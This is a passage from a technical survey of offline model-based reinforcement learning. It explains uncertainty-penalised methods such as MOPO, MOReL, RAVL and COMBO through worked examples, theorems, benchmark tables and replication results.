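In halfcheetah-jump, the agent that generated the data had learned to run, with the reward for speed capped at 3. The new reward adds 15 times the robot's height above its starting position. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot had learned to run straight ahead, and the new reward is based on its speed in a direction 30 degrees to one side. The figures below are returns, not normalised scores, averaged over six runs for MOPO and three for the others.

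| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes, average | −1022.6 | 866.7 |
| Recorded episodes, best | 1808.6 | 2311.9 |
| SAC | −3588.2 ± 1436 | −966.4 ± 778 |
| BEAR | 16.8 ± 60 | 1658.2 ± 16 |
| BRAC-v | 871 ± 41 | 2333 ± 139 |
| MBPO | 2971.4 ± 1262 | 13.6 ± 66 |
| MOPO | 4016.6 ± 144 | 2530.9 ± 137 |

On the jumping task, MOPO earned a return of 4,016.6, more than twice that of the best recorded episode. The speed reward is capped at 3 per step, so running alone could earn at most 3,000 in 1,000 steps, and the robot must also have gained height. This suggests that the policy left the data. Beating the best recorded episode does not by itself prove that, because stitching can do the same.

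Ant-angle is weaker evidence. The task changes little, since an ant that runs straight ahead already moves in the new direction at 87% of its speed. BRAC-v, a model-free method, scored 2,333, above the best recorded trajectory's 2,311.9, although Yu and colleagues write that model-free methods cannot outperform that trajectory. MOPO's lead over BRAC-v is about 200, less than one and a half standard deviations of either method's score.

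They also varied the angle to find the limit. At 45 degrees MOPO averaged 2,571, below the best recorded return of 3,169. At 60 degrees it averaged 841, about the same as the average recorded episode (847), and at 90 degrees its return was −503. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO fails when the new task requires states completely outside the data. Later studies of new tasks have examined this limit more closely.

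Both experiments also depart from the algorithm above by using random actions in the model rollouts instead of the policy's. This worked better, perhaps because random actions explored more unfamiliar states. The rollouts lasted 25 steps for the ant. The datasets were also favourable, because a full training history contains a lot of clumsy, varied movement as well as running.

MOPO's gain was less certain in a simulator of HIV treatment, where the policy sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO averaged 13,485 and BEAR 11,709, but MOPO's standard deviation over three runs was 3,901. The best recorded episode scored 15,986, and a SAC agent trained online reached 25,716.

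### What the penalty contributes

The appendix to the MOPO paper compares versions of the algorithm with parts removed or replaced. "Disagreement" sets u to the largest distance between one network's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. "True error" sets u to the model's actual error, which can only be computed with the simulator. All figures are returns.

| Version | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
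|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| True error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |
| MOPO without penalty | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO | 5598 ± 1285 | 1022 ± 586 | 2971 ± 1262 | 14 ± 65 |
| MBPO with one network | 2247 ± 581 | 500 ± 34 | −69 ± 1936 | −720 ± 728 |

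On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty didn't change the average return but made the runs less consistent. On the changed tasks, where the policy has more reason to visit unfamiliar states, the penalty made the difference between success and failure. The standard deviation of 5,625 on halfcheetah-jump implies that some runs without the penalty did well and others failed badly.

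Using several networks also helps without a penalty. MBPO did much worse with one network than with an ensemble on all four tasks. A likely reason is that the ensemble's rollouts switch between networks at random, so a policy gains less from an error that only one network makes.

The exact form of u mattered less. The two penalties gave nearly equal results on the D4RL data, though the predicted standard deviation did better on the new tasks. Replacing the largest standard deviation in the ensemble with the average made no clear difference on halfcheetah-jump (4,166 against 4,141 over three runs). Even using the true error as the penalty improved results on only one of the two tasks where Yu and colleagues could test it. They take this as a sign that their estimate is good enough, at least on these tasks.

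### The penalty on real robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used the same penalised reward to train a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, and a humanoid, Unitree G1, to walk at a commanded velocity. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used uncertainty-penalised, model-based offline learning for full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

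They changed both the model and the learning algorithm. Their dynamics model, RWM-O (renamed RWM-U in a January 2026 revision), takes the last 32 observations as input. It is trained to predict eight steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, so it learns to cope with accumulating errors. Five output networks share the rest of the model, and u is the variance of their mean predictions. Because u measures ensemble disagreement, it targets only epistemic uncertainty. In tests on ANYmal, u rose along with the model's error as rollouts grew longer.

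The learning algorithm, MOPO-PPO, replaces SAC with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from new rollouts of the current policy and limits how much each update can change it. Li and colleagues chose PPO because roboticists have found it more reliable for legged robots than methods with an off-policy critic. MOPO-PPO's rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, compared with one or five steps for MOPO on D4RL. Model errors are far more likely over these longer rollouts, so the penalty matters more.

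With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high returns in the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robots collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements. A value of 1 gave stable walking. The usable range therefore lay between 0.5 and 2, and Li and colleagues found it by testing the policies outside the model.

They also varied the share of real data in a dataset of one million transitions for ANYmal. The real data came from running a walking policy on the robot, and the rest came from a simulator, where they had recorded that policy's whole training history. The scores below are for the real robot.

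| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, without a learned model, scored 0.88. The best mixture, which contained 200,000 real transitions (about an hour of walking), scored higher than both.

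More real data made the result worse, even though the data came from the robot that would run the policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since a competent policy on expensive hardware rarely falls, and a model that has seen few falls predicts them poorly. The penalty can keep a policy away from such states, but it cannot supply the missing data. In this system, the simulator supplied examples of falls and contact measurements that the real robot could not provide, and a project with only careful recordings from a real machine would lack both.

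## MOReL: ending the episode where the model is unreliable

MOPO penalizes a policy for each uncertain step but lets the rollout continue. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed a harsher rule. The first time a simulated rollout reaches a state-action pair where the model is unreliable, the episode ends, and the policy receives a very low reward at every step from then on. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) classes MOReL as a constraint on the model rather than on the policy or the value function.

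### The pessimistic process

MOReL first trains a dynamics model on the dataset, then uses an unknown state-action detector to classify every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown otherwise.

The model and the detector together define a new decision process, the pessimistic MDP. It has all the original states and one more, HALT:

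- after a known pair, the next state comes from the learned model;
- after an unknown pair, the next state is HALT;
- every action in HALT leads back to HALT;
- the reward is −κ at every step in HALT and the ordinary reward everywhere else.

Entering HALT therefore gives a return of −κ/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the theory uses κ = R_max, so that nothing in the real environment can be worse than HALT. A poorly chosen κ could lead the policy to seek out HALT. For example, suppose κ = 0 and the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. A policy could then improve its return by heading straight for the nearest unknown pair.

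In the toy version of Hopper, the hard push at landing is missing from the data, so it counts as unknown. A faulty model made this push look profitable, but in the pessimistic process the push leads to HALT, whatever next state the model predicts. With κ = 3 and γ = 0.9, the push is worth 1 − 0.9 × 30 = −26, so the robot instead sits down in the crouch and earns 3.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use ordinary planning to search for the best policy in the pessimistic process, without a behaviour constraint or a further penalty. HALT in effect builds the survival instinct that Li and colleagues found into the environment.

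Earlier work used similar constructions, including R-MAX, an online algorithm that treats unknown states as maximally rewarding to attract the agent to them. One NeurIPS reviewer of *MOReL* (2020) wrote that earlier model-based research had already explored such ideas well, and that the paper's contribution was mostly to bring them to modern offline benchmarks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π,M) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and J(π,P) its return in the pessimistic process. Let T be the hitting time, the step at which π first meets an unknown pair when it runs in the real environment. T is infinite if that never happens. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for every policy,

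J(π,P) ≤ J(π,M) + e

J(π,P) ≥ J(π,M) − e − [2R_max/(1 − γ)] × E[γᵀ]

where γᵀ is γ to the power T, and

e = [2R_max/(1 − γ)] × D(ρ₀,ρ̂₀) + [2γR_max/(1 − γ)²] × α

Here, ρ₀ is the true distribution of starting states, ρ̂₀ is its estimate from the data, and D is the total variation distance between them.

Two returns can differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), the gap between earning R_max forever and earning −R_max forever. An error in the starting distribution can reduce the return by at most this gap times the share of probability it misplaces. On known pairs, the model can misplace a share α at every step, and summing these errors over discounted time steps produces the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the α term. When the policy reaches an unknown pair, the pessimistic process gives the rest of the episode the worst possible return. This reduces the total return by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), discounted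 by the T steps before it happens.

The hitting-time term appears only in the second inequality, because HALT can make a policy look worse than it is but never better. The return in the pessimistic process is therefore a lower bound on the real return, up to e.

Corollary 2 turns this into a guarantee for the policy π̂ that MOReL returns. If the planner comes within ε_π of the best possible return in the pessimistic process, then

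J(π*,M) − J(π̂,M) ≤ ε_π + 2e + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] × E[γᵀ]

where T is now the hitting time of the optimal policy π*. The proof follows the bandit argument, with the theorem's two inequalities in place of the confidence intervals.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the optimal policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair at step 100, the hitting-time term is 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, which is more than a third of the range. If it first reaches one at step 500, the term is about 1.3. The data therefore have to cover the optimal policy's early steps well, but gaps late in a long task hardly affect the bound.

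E[γᵀ] gives the most weight to early encounters with unknown pairs. Suppose the optimal policy reaches an unknown pair at step 10 in one episode out of ten. The term is then 200 × 0.1 × 0.904, or about 18, even though the other nine episodes never reach an unknown pair.

Unlike the uncertainty term in MOPO's guarantee, the hitting time is defined in the real environment, so an early model error cannot make a well-covered policy count as poorly covered. However, MOReL's bound treats all reward after the first unknown state-action pair as lost, while MOPO's bound sums the uncertainty of individual steps, so a single doubtful step may add little.

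The corollary also requires a very small model error to be informative. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the model-error term contributes 396 to the bound, although the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200. With α = 0.001, the term is still about 40.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that α = 0 always seems to be the best choice under the theorem, although the detector would then mark everything as unknown. However, the hitting time also depends on α. A smaller α shrinks the model-error term but moves more pairs into the unknown set, so the optimal policy reaches one sooner. The best α balances these two effects. The theorem does not give its value, because computing the optimal policy's hitting time requires knowing the optimal policy.

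### Why some loss is unavoidable

The hitting-time term may look like a result of MOReL's harshness. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind affects every offline method. Let ε be the discounted share of its time that the optimal policy spends on pairs missing from the data. Since E[γᵀ] is at most ε/(1 − γ), the hitting-time term is at most

2R_max ε/(1 − γ)²

Their Proposition 4 states that for every γ from 0.95 up to 1, and every sufficiently small ε, there are an environment and a data-collecting policy for which any method that learns only from the data loses at least

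R_max ε / [4(1 − γ)² ln(1/(1 − γ))]

A pair of environments illustrates why. In both, the dataset shows one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives −1. The agent can stay where it is and receive 0, or pull a lever that leads to one of these states, but the dataset doesn't include the outcome of pulling it. The lever leads to the good state in the first environment and the bad state in the second. Since both environments produce the same dataset, a learner must behave the same way in both. With γ = 0.99, pulling the lever gives a return of 99 or −99. Compared with the optimal policy, a learner that never pulls it loses 99 in the first environment, one that always does loses 99 in the second, and one that decides by a coin toss loses 49.5 on average in each. The optimal policy spends only one step outside the data, yet any learner loses at least 49.5 in one of the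 environments, which is half of the best possible return in the first.

Because the two bounds have the same dependence on ε and 1/(1 − γ)² apart from the logarithm, Kidambi and colleagues call MOReL minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. The bounds can still differ greatly in size. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the upper bound is 20 and the lower bound is about 0.54. The result also concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that MOReL does as well as possible in an environment where nearby recorded actions give good evidence about what the lever does.

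### Four networks and a threshold

The detector in the theorem requires a guarantee about the model's error, which neural networks do not provide. Benechehab and colleagues' objection to total variation in MOPO also applies here, because a strict detector would mark every state-action pair in the deterministic walkers as unknown.

Kidambi and colleagues instead train four networks from different starting weights, with the data in different orders. For each pair, they compute the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states:

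disc(s,a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s,a) − fⱼ(s,a)‖

The pair is unknown if this disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the four networks predict that Hopper will lean forward by 5, 6, 6 and 7 degrees, the disagreement is 2. If they predict 5, 6, 7 and 15, it is 10, so one outlying prediction is enough to end the episode. Yu and colleagues tried a disagreement penalty that uses the largest distance from the ensemble's average, which would be 6.75 in the second case.

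MOReL plans with natural policy gradient, an on-policy algorithm that improves the policy directly from the returns of its own rollouts. The policy can start as a behavioural clone of the data. Because rollouts stop when they reach an unknown state-action pair, they can be much longer than MOPO's one to five steps. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, put them at about half an episode, but add that these lengths require extensive tuning of the coefficient that scales the threshold. Errors that stay below the threshold at each step can also build up over hundreds of steps.

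Two NeurIPS reviewers asked how strongly the results depend on this threshold, and one called the way of setting it ad hoc. The threshold matters much more than α, its counterpart in the theorem, which at least has a defined meaning. A low threshold confines the policy to the most common recorded behaviour, and a high one lets it exploit the model's errors.

### Results, and a later replication

Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, using five datasets of a million steps for each environment. One dataset came entirely from a partly trained policy, and the other four mixed data from that policy, a noisier version of it and a random policy. MOReL had the highest return in 12 of these 20 settings. The next-best method, a variant of BRAC, had the highest return in five.

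The MOReL paper also compared data from the partly trained policy with data from a purely random one. On Hopper, MOReL's policy scored about 3,640 with the partly trained data and 2,350 with the random data. On Ant, it scored about 3,660 and 1,000, the latter being roughly the score for staying upright through an episode without going anywhere. The hitting-time term predicts this kind of gap, because a robot that acts at random soon falls, so good behaviour leaves the random data within a few steps.

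The most informative experiment removed the HALT state and ran the same planner in the unmodified model. The policy's real return rose at first, often to the level of the best model-free methods, then became unstable and fell as planning continued. This makes planning without HALT risky offline, because finding the good early policy would have required running the policies in the real environment. When the planner used the pessimistic process instead, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in that process stayed close to the real one and never exceeded it by much.

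On D4RL, Kidambi and colleagues reported an average score of 64.42 for MOReL over the 12 walker datasets, compared with 54.85 for CQL and 36.58 for MOPO. Five years later, Jackson and colleagues reimplemented ten offline algorithms in a common code base and trained each with five seeds. The table compares their MOReL and MOPO scores with the original MOReL scores.

| Dataset | MOReL, original | MOReL, Jackson and colleagues | MOPO, Jackson and colleagues |
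|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 25.6 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, random | 53.6 | 21.9 | 31.4 |
| Walker2d, random | 37.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 95.4 | 27.0 | 46.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 77.8 | 16.4 | 81.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.2 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 93.6 | 47.4 | 86.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 49.8 | −0.2 | 11.7 |
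| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 53.3 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 108.7 | 77.0 | 25.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 95.6 | 21.7 | 110.0 |
| Average | 64.4 | 37.0 | 54.2 |

In the original papers, MOReL beats MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets and loses to it on all four HalfCheetah datasets. In the replication, MOPO is ahead on ten of the 12 datasets, and MOReL does worst on Walker2d. The replication results don't support the explanation that MOReL has an advantage on Hopper and Walker2d because these robots can fall, which makes leaving the data as final as it is under HALT, while HalfCheetah episodes continue whatever happens.

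However, Jackson and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly. Their model-based methods train the policy with an ensemble version of SAC or with CQL's update, while the original MOReL used natural policy gradient. None of the three other code libraries in their comparison includes a version of MOReL to check theirs against. The two MOReL columns may also refer to different versions of the datasets, so comparing MOReL with MOPO within the replication is more reliable than comparing those two columns.

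The spread between seeds suggests that MOReL often failed outright. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, it scored 21.7 with a standard deviation of 48.8, which is almost exactly what one run near 109 and four near zero would give. The score on the medium data, 16.4 ± 36.9, fits the same pattern. The pessimistic process can evidently work on this robot, but its success seems to depend on the planner and the tuning as much as on pessimism itself.

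Jackson and colleagues also count the original paper among those that tuned their settings extensively by running policies in the target environment. They instead drew settings at random from the published ranges and allowed a limited number of test episodes for choosing among the resulting policies. Under these conditions, MOReL, MOPO and a related method, COMBO, did poorly on every dataset outside locomotion, where none ranked higher than sixth of ten or beat behavioural cloning. The original papers had tested only locomotion, so the published ranges may not suit other tasks.

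### Hard and soft penalties

The reviewers also objected that MOReL's HALT rule treats all unknown state-action pairs alike. It would seem more natural to penalise a pair more heavily when the data provide less information about it, as MOPO tries to do.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot can follow a known path that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted value of 10. It can also take a shortcut that begins with one uncertain step, which gives a reward of 0, and continues through known states that give a reward of 3 at every step. The shortcut's true value is therefore 0.9 × 30 = 27. Suppose also that the model predicts all of this correctly.

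Under MOPO, the shortcut is worth 27 − λu, where u is the estimated error of the uncertain step, so the agent takes it if λu is below 17. Under MOReL, the uncertain step leads to HALT, and the shortcut is worth 0.9 × (−10κ) = −9κ. No κ of zero or more makes that better than 10, so the agent never takes the shortcut, even if the reward beyond it were 3,000 a step instead of 3. Only raising the threshold until the step counts as known would change this, and the step would then carry no penalty.

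If the model is right, avoiding the shortcut leaves MOReL with a total reward 17 lower than MOPO's. If the model is wrong and the uncertain step ends in a fall, with no reward afterwards, taking the shortcut leaves MOPO's total 10 lower than MOReL's. On average, the shortcut is then worth taking if it works more than 37% of the time. If the fall also wrecks a machine, equivalent to a reward of −100, the shortcut has to work about 87% of the time.

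If a soft penalty is too small, the policy can exploit the same model error at every step. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot can stay in an uncertain region and collect a reward of 3 per step, and that λu there is 1. The penalised reward is then 2 per step, or 20 over ten steps, so MOPO prefers staying there to a real return of 10. MOReL ends the episode at the first unknown step, so the policy cannot keep collecting the falsely predicted reward.

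The hard stop is the right choice when an error can be catastrophic or irreversible, when the ensemble distinguishes familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones but does not usefully estimate the size of the error, and when the data already contain a good policy from start to finish. A soft penalty suits tasks where mistakes do limited harm, where u tracks the real error reasonably well, and where the best behaviour has to cross a gap in the data. A robot arm sorting parcels might reasonably take the shortcut. Drug dosing is a clearer case for HALT, provided that the recorded treatments include a good one.

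*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping with a reward penalty. Its model assigns each candidate next state an energy, which is lower for more plausible states. The rollout stops if even the lowest-energy candidate is above a threshold. Otherwise, several models each predict next states, the critic values them, and the algorithm subtracts λ times the spread of those values from the reward.

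In the shortcut example, if all five models lead to states worth 30, the spread in value is zero and crossing carries no penalty, even if the models disagree about the robot's exact position. If one of the five predicts a fall worth 0, the average is 24 and the spread is 12, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 24 − 12λ. This is better than the known path if λ is below about 0.97. Fang and colleagues report higher scores than earlier methods, especially where the dynamics are irregular or the data sparse. They value everything after a stop at 0 rather than at −κ forever, which is harmless when rewards are positive but could make stopping attractive in tasks with negative rewards.

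A rollout can also stop without any penalty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) distinguish termination, after which all future rewards are zero, from truncation, after which the critic's estimate replaces the rest of the return. They truncate a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the critic correctly values the states beyond the uncertain step, the shortcut keeps its full value of 27 and the agent takes it. The threshold only limits how far the model's errors can build up, and truncation itself does not protect the agent if the critic misjudges those states.

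## Measuring model uncertainty and setting the penalty

MOPO's penalty and MOReL's threshold both depend on an uncertainty estimate computed from an ensemble, and they protect the policy only if that estimate is large where the model is wrong. The theorems assume this is true, but for trained networks it has to be checked. These checks have also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why the penalties help.

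### Three measures, and an error that none of them detects

Each network in a typical ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation. MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation, and MOReL uses the largest gap between two means. A common measure elsewhere in machine learning combines both kinds of information:

combined variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

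Suppose four networks predict how many degrees Hopper will lean after a push, and all four predict the same standard deviation.

| Situation | Predicted means | Largest standard deviation | Largest gap | Combined standard deviation | Real lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outcome, many recordings | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 on average, with a spread of 3 |
| Unfamiliar push, networks differ | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 1 | 8 | 3.3 | 12 |
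| Unfamiliar push, networks agree | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40, a fall |

MOPO's measure is highest for the random outcome, where the model is correct, and does not flag the unfamiliar push, where the networks disagree. MOReL's measure gets both right. All three measures are low in the last row, where the error is largest. This can happen if the lean grew steadily with force in every recorded push, but the foot slips under some stronger push than any recorded. The networks have the same design and data, so they all continue the trend. Disagreement measures how much the networks' random starting weights affect a prediction, and here those weights have almost no effect.

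Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ensembles are vulnerable to badly specified models and work best with large datasets. Their penalty is the average distance to the nearest recorded state-action pairs. They measure the distance between two pairs by how much the model's predicted next state changes along a path from one to the other. This penalises an unusually hard push even if all the networks agree about it. But distance doesn't measure error either, so if the trend in the data does continue to harder pushes, the penalty discourages an action that the model predicts correctly.

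### Comparing the penalties with the true error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used two tests to compare six penalties with the model's true error, which a simulator can supply. In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets for the same robot. In the exploitation test, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each step of those policies' model rollouts in the simulator.

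The table shows rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means the penalty ranks all the steps in the same order as their errors. The last two penalties compare the full probability distributions that the networks predict.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
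| Largest gap (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Combined variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One network against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The combined measures perform best, though only slightly better than MOReL's. On HalfCheetah, the four useful penalties all perform clearly worse on exploited rollouts, which they are meant to detect.

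A threshold needs only a good ranking, but a penalty subtracted from the reward also has to be roughly proportional to the error. The linear correlation never exceeded 0.67, and for MOPO's measure it was between 0.41 and 0.55. Neither correlation tests whether u is at least as large as the error everywhere, as MOPO's theorem requires.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect large model errors. Errors came in spikes rather than simply building up during a rollout, and the rollout could return to realistic states after a spike. Given one step from the worst 10% and one from the rest, the combined standard deviation was higher for the worse step about 90% of the time. The worst 1% of steps were harder to pick out. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps belonged to that group. Under MOReL's rule, each wrongly flagged step would end an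 episode.

The penalties were worse at detecting steps far from the dataset, because the model sometimes predicted such steps well, which kept the penalty low. Lu and colleagues suggest that these new but accurately predicted steps may explain why model-based methods succeed. A behaviour constraint would exclude many of them.

### What retuning changed

Yu and colleagues had mostly tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length, while Lu and colleagues searched a much wider range. They found that measures based on a maximum tend to grow as networks are added, so a λ tuned for seven networks may be wrong for 12. The combined measures changed much less. They also found that no single ensemble size was best in every case.

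They first used the same settings on all 12 D4RL walker datasets (v0): the combined standard deviation, 20-step rollouts, and a rule that adjusts λ during training towards a fixed target. The average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their rerun of MOPO, which used settings chosen for each dataset. Taking the better of two such configurations on each dataset raised the average to 57.8.

They then tuned each dataset separately with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. The average rose to 65.2, with statistically significant gains over MOPO on nine of the 12 datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 using MOPO's own penalty with λ = 39, 43-step rollouts and 12 networks. Benechehab and colleagues had improved the score on this dataset by replacing the ensemble, but this result shows that an ensemble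 can also do well with the right settings.

The chosen λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the rollout length from 5 to 47 steps, with no obvious pattern. Some of the variation in λ reflects the different scales of the penalties. The shape of the penalty also affected performance. Although variance is the square of standard deviation, it never did well on Hopper and was clearly better on HalfCheetah.

An offline learner could not run such a search, so the result with a single configuration, 49.0, is the better guide to offline use. However, Lu and colleagues chose that configuration after studying model errors in the HalfCheetah and Hopper simulators.

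### Values that no update corrects

Short rollouts limit the effect of model errors, but Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that short rollouts cause another problem, even when the model is perfect.

In one example, a robot moves along a line by at most 1 unit per step. The recorded states lie between 0 and 2, and each rollout lasts three steps.

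1. A rollout from position 2 goes to 3, then 4, then 5, and so supplies the transitions 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5.
2. Training on these transitions updates the values of positions 2, 3 and 4.
3. The value of position 5 enters the target for 4→5, but no transition starts at 5, so no update corrects it.
4. Further rollouts don't help, because no policy can reach position 5 before the last step.

If the true value is 0 everywhere, γ is 0.9, and the critic estimates the value of position 5 as 50, the targets for positions 4, 3 and 2 become 45, 40.5 and about 36.5. The policy then moves toward position 5, even though the model predicted every transition correctly. With a neural network, the estimates can also keep growing, as they do in the toy version of Hopper.

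Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach states" for states that a rollout can reach only at its last step. These states cause a form of the extrapolation error found in ordinary offline learning, except that the target uses a state from which the agent never acts, rather than an action missing from the data. MOPO's theorem assumes complete rollouts, so it does not cover this case.

The failure also occurred in a two-dimensional task with known dynamics, using ten-step rollouts where a full episode lasts 30 steps. Returns improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to move toward unvisited states, eventually regardless of the reward. It succeeded when the correct values were inserted only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states.

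### The test with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues next replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics on D4RL. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on model uncertainty is zero, and all methods that rely on such a penalty become the same algorithm. The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, a strong method that uses such a penalty, and with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. "Learned" and "perfect" refer to the dynamics model.

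| Dataset | MOBILE, learned | No penalty, perfect | RAVL, learned | RAVL, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
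| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model and no penalty, performance collapsed on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah was much less affected, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

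Sims and colleagues argue that on D4RL, penalties work mostly by accident, rather than mainly by keeping the policy from exploiting model errors, as is usually assumed. They say this is because model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. They found that the penalties rise with disagreement among critics, which marks these states. They also found that the rewards predicted in model rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, while explaining the exploding value estimates would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million.

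The test shows that short rollouts can ruin training even when the model has no error. It does not rule out harm from model errors, and other experiments suggest that they do cause harm. Kidambi and colleagues' planner learned from the returns of much longer rollouts, but its real performance still collapsed without HALT. Lu and colleagues found policies whose returns the model greatly overestimated. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem and note that models of the D4RL robots are unusually accurate. Model error could matter more on a task that is harder to model.

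### Taking the lowest of several critics

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) moves the pessimism from the model to the critic. It trains N critics and gives them all the target

r + γ × (lowest of the N estimates for the next state and action)

The critics learn from the same transitions and tend to agree about the states whose values are updated. They are not trained on the values of edge-of-reach states, so their estimates there differ and the lowest is likely to be well below the average. RAVL also uses a term from EDAC that keeps the critics from becoming too similar. EDAC is a model-free method that uses the lowest of many critics in the same way.

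The same rule has different effects in EDAC and RAVL. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions, so their estimates diverge for any action that differs much from recorded behaviour. RAVL trains its critics on rollouts of the current policy, so the policy can depart from recorded behaviour without a penalty in any state that its rollouts reach before their last step.

With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 over 12 walker datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO, calculated from scores listed by Sims and colleagues. Its main advantage is that it still works when the model is more accurate. Sims and colleagues suggest adding a model-uncertainty penalty to RAVL when model errors are large.

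### Changing the critic, the model or the penalty

*COMBO* (2021) drops the uncertainty estimate, which it describes as potentially unreliable with deep networks. It trains on recorded and simulated transitions and, like CQL, lowers some values and raises others. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the quantity that the critic minimises:

β × (average Q over simulated pairs − average Q over recorded pairs) + ½ × (average squared error against the usual target)

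Suppose each pair had its own table entry, and half of the training transitions were recorded and half simulated. At the minimum, a pair that occurs only in simulation would be 2β below its target, one that occurs only in the data would be 2β above it, and one equally common in both would be at its target. The model's accuracy does not affect these shifts. COMBO would therefore lower the value of the hard push on which all four networks wrongly agreed, but it would lower the value of a correctly predicted new action by the same amount.

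*RAMBO-RL* (2022) makes the model itself pessimistic. Policy and model play a game in which the policy tries to raise its value and the model tries to lower it. The model minimises

λ × (value of the policy) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

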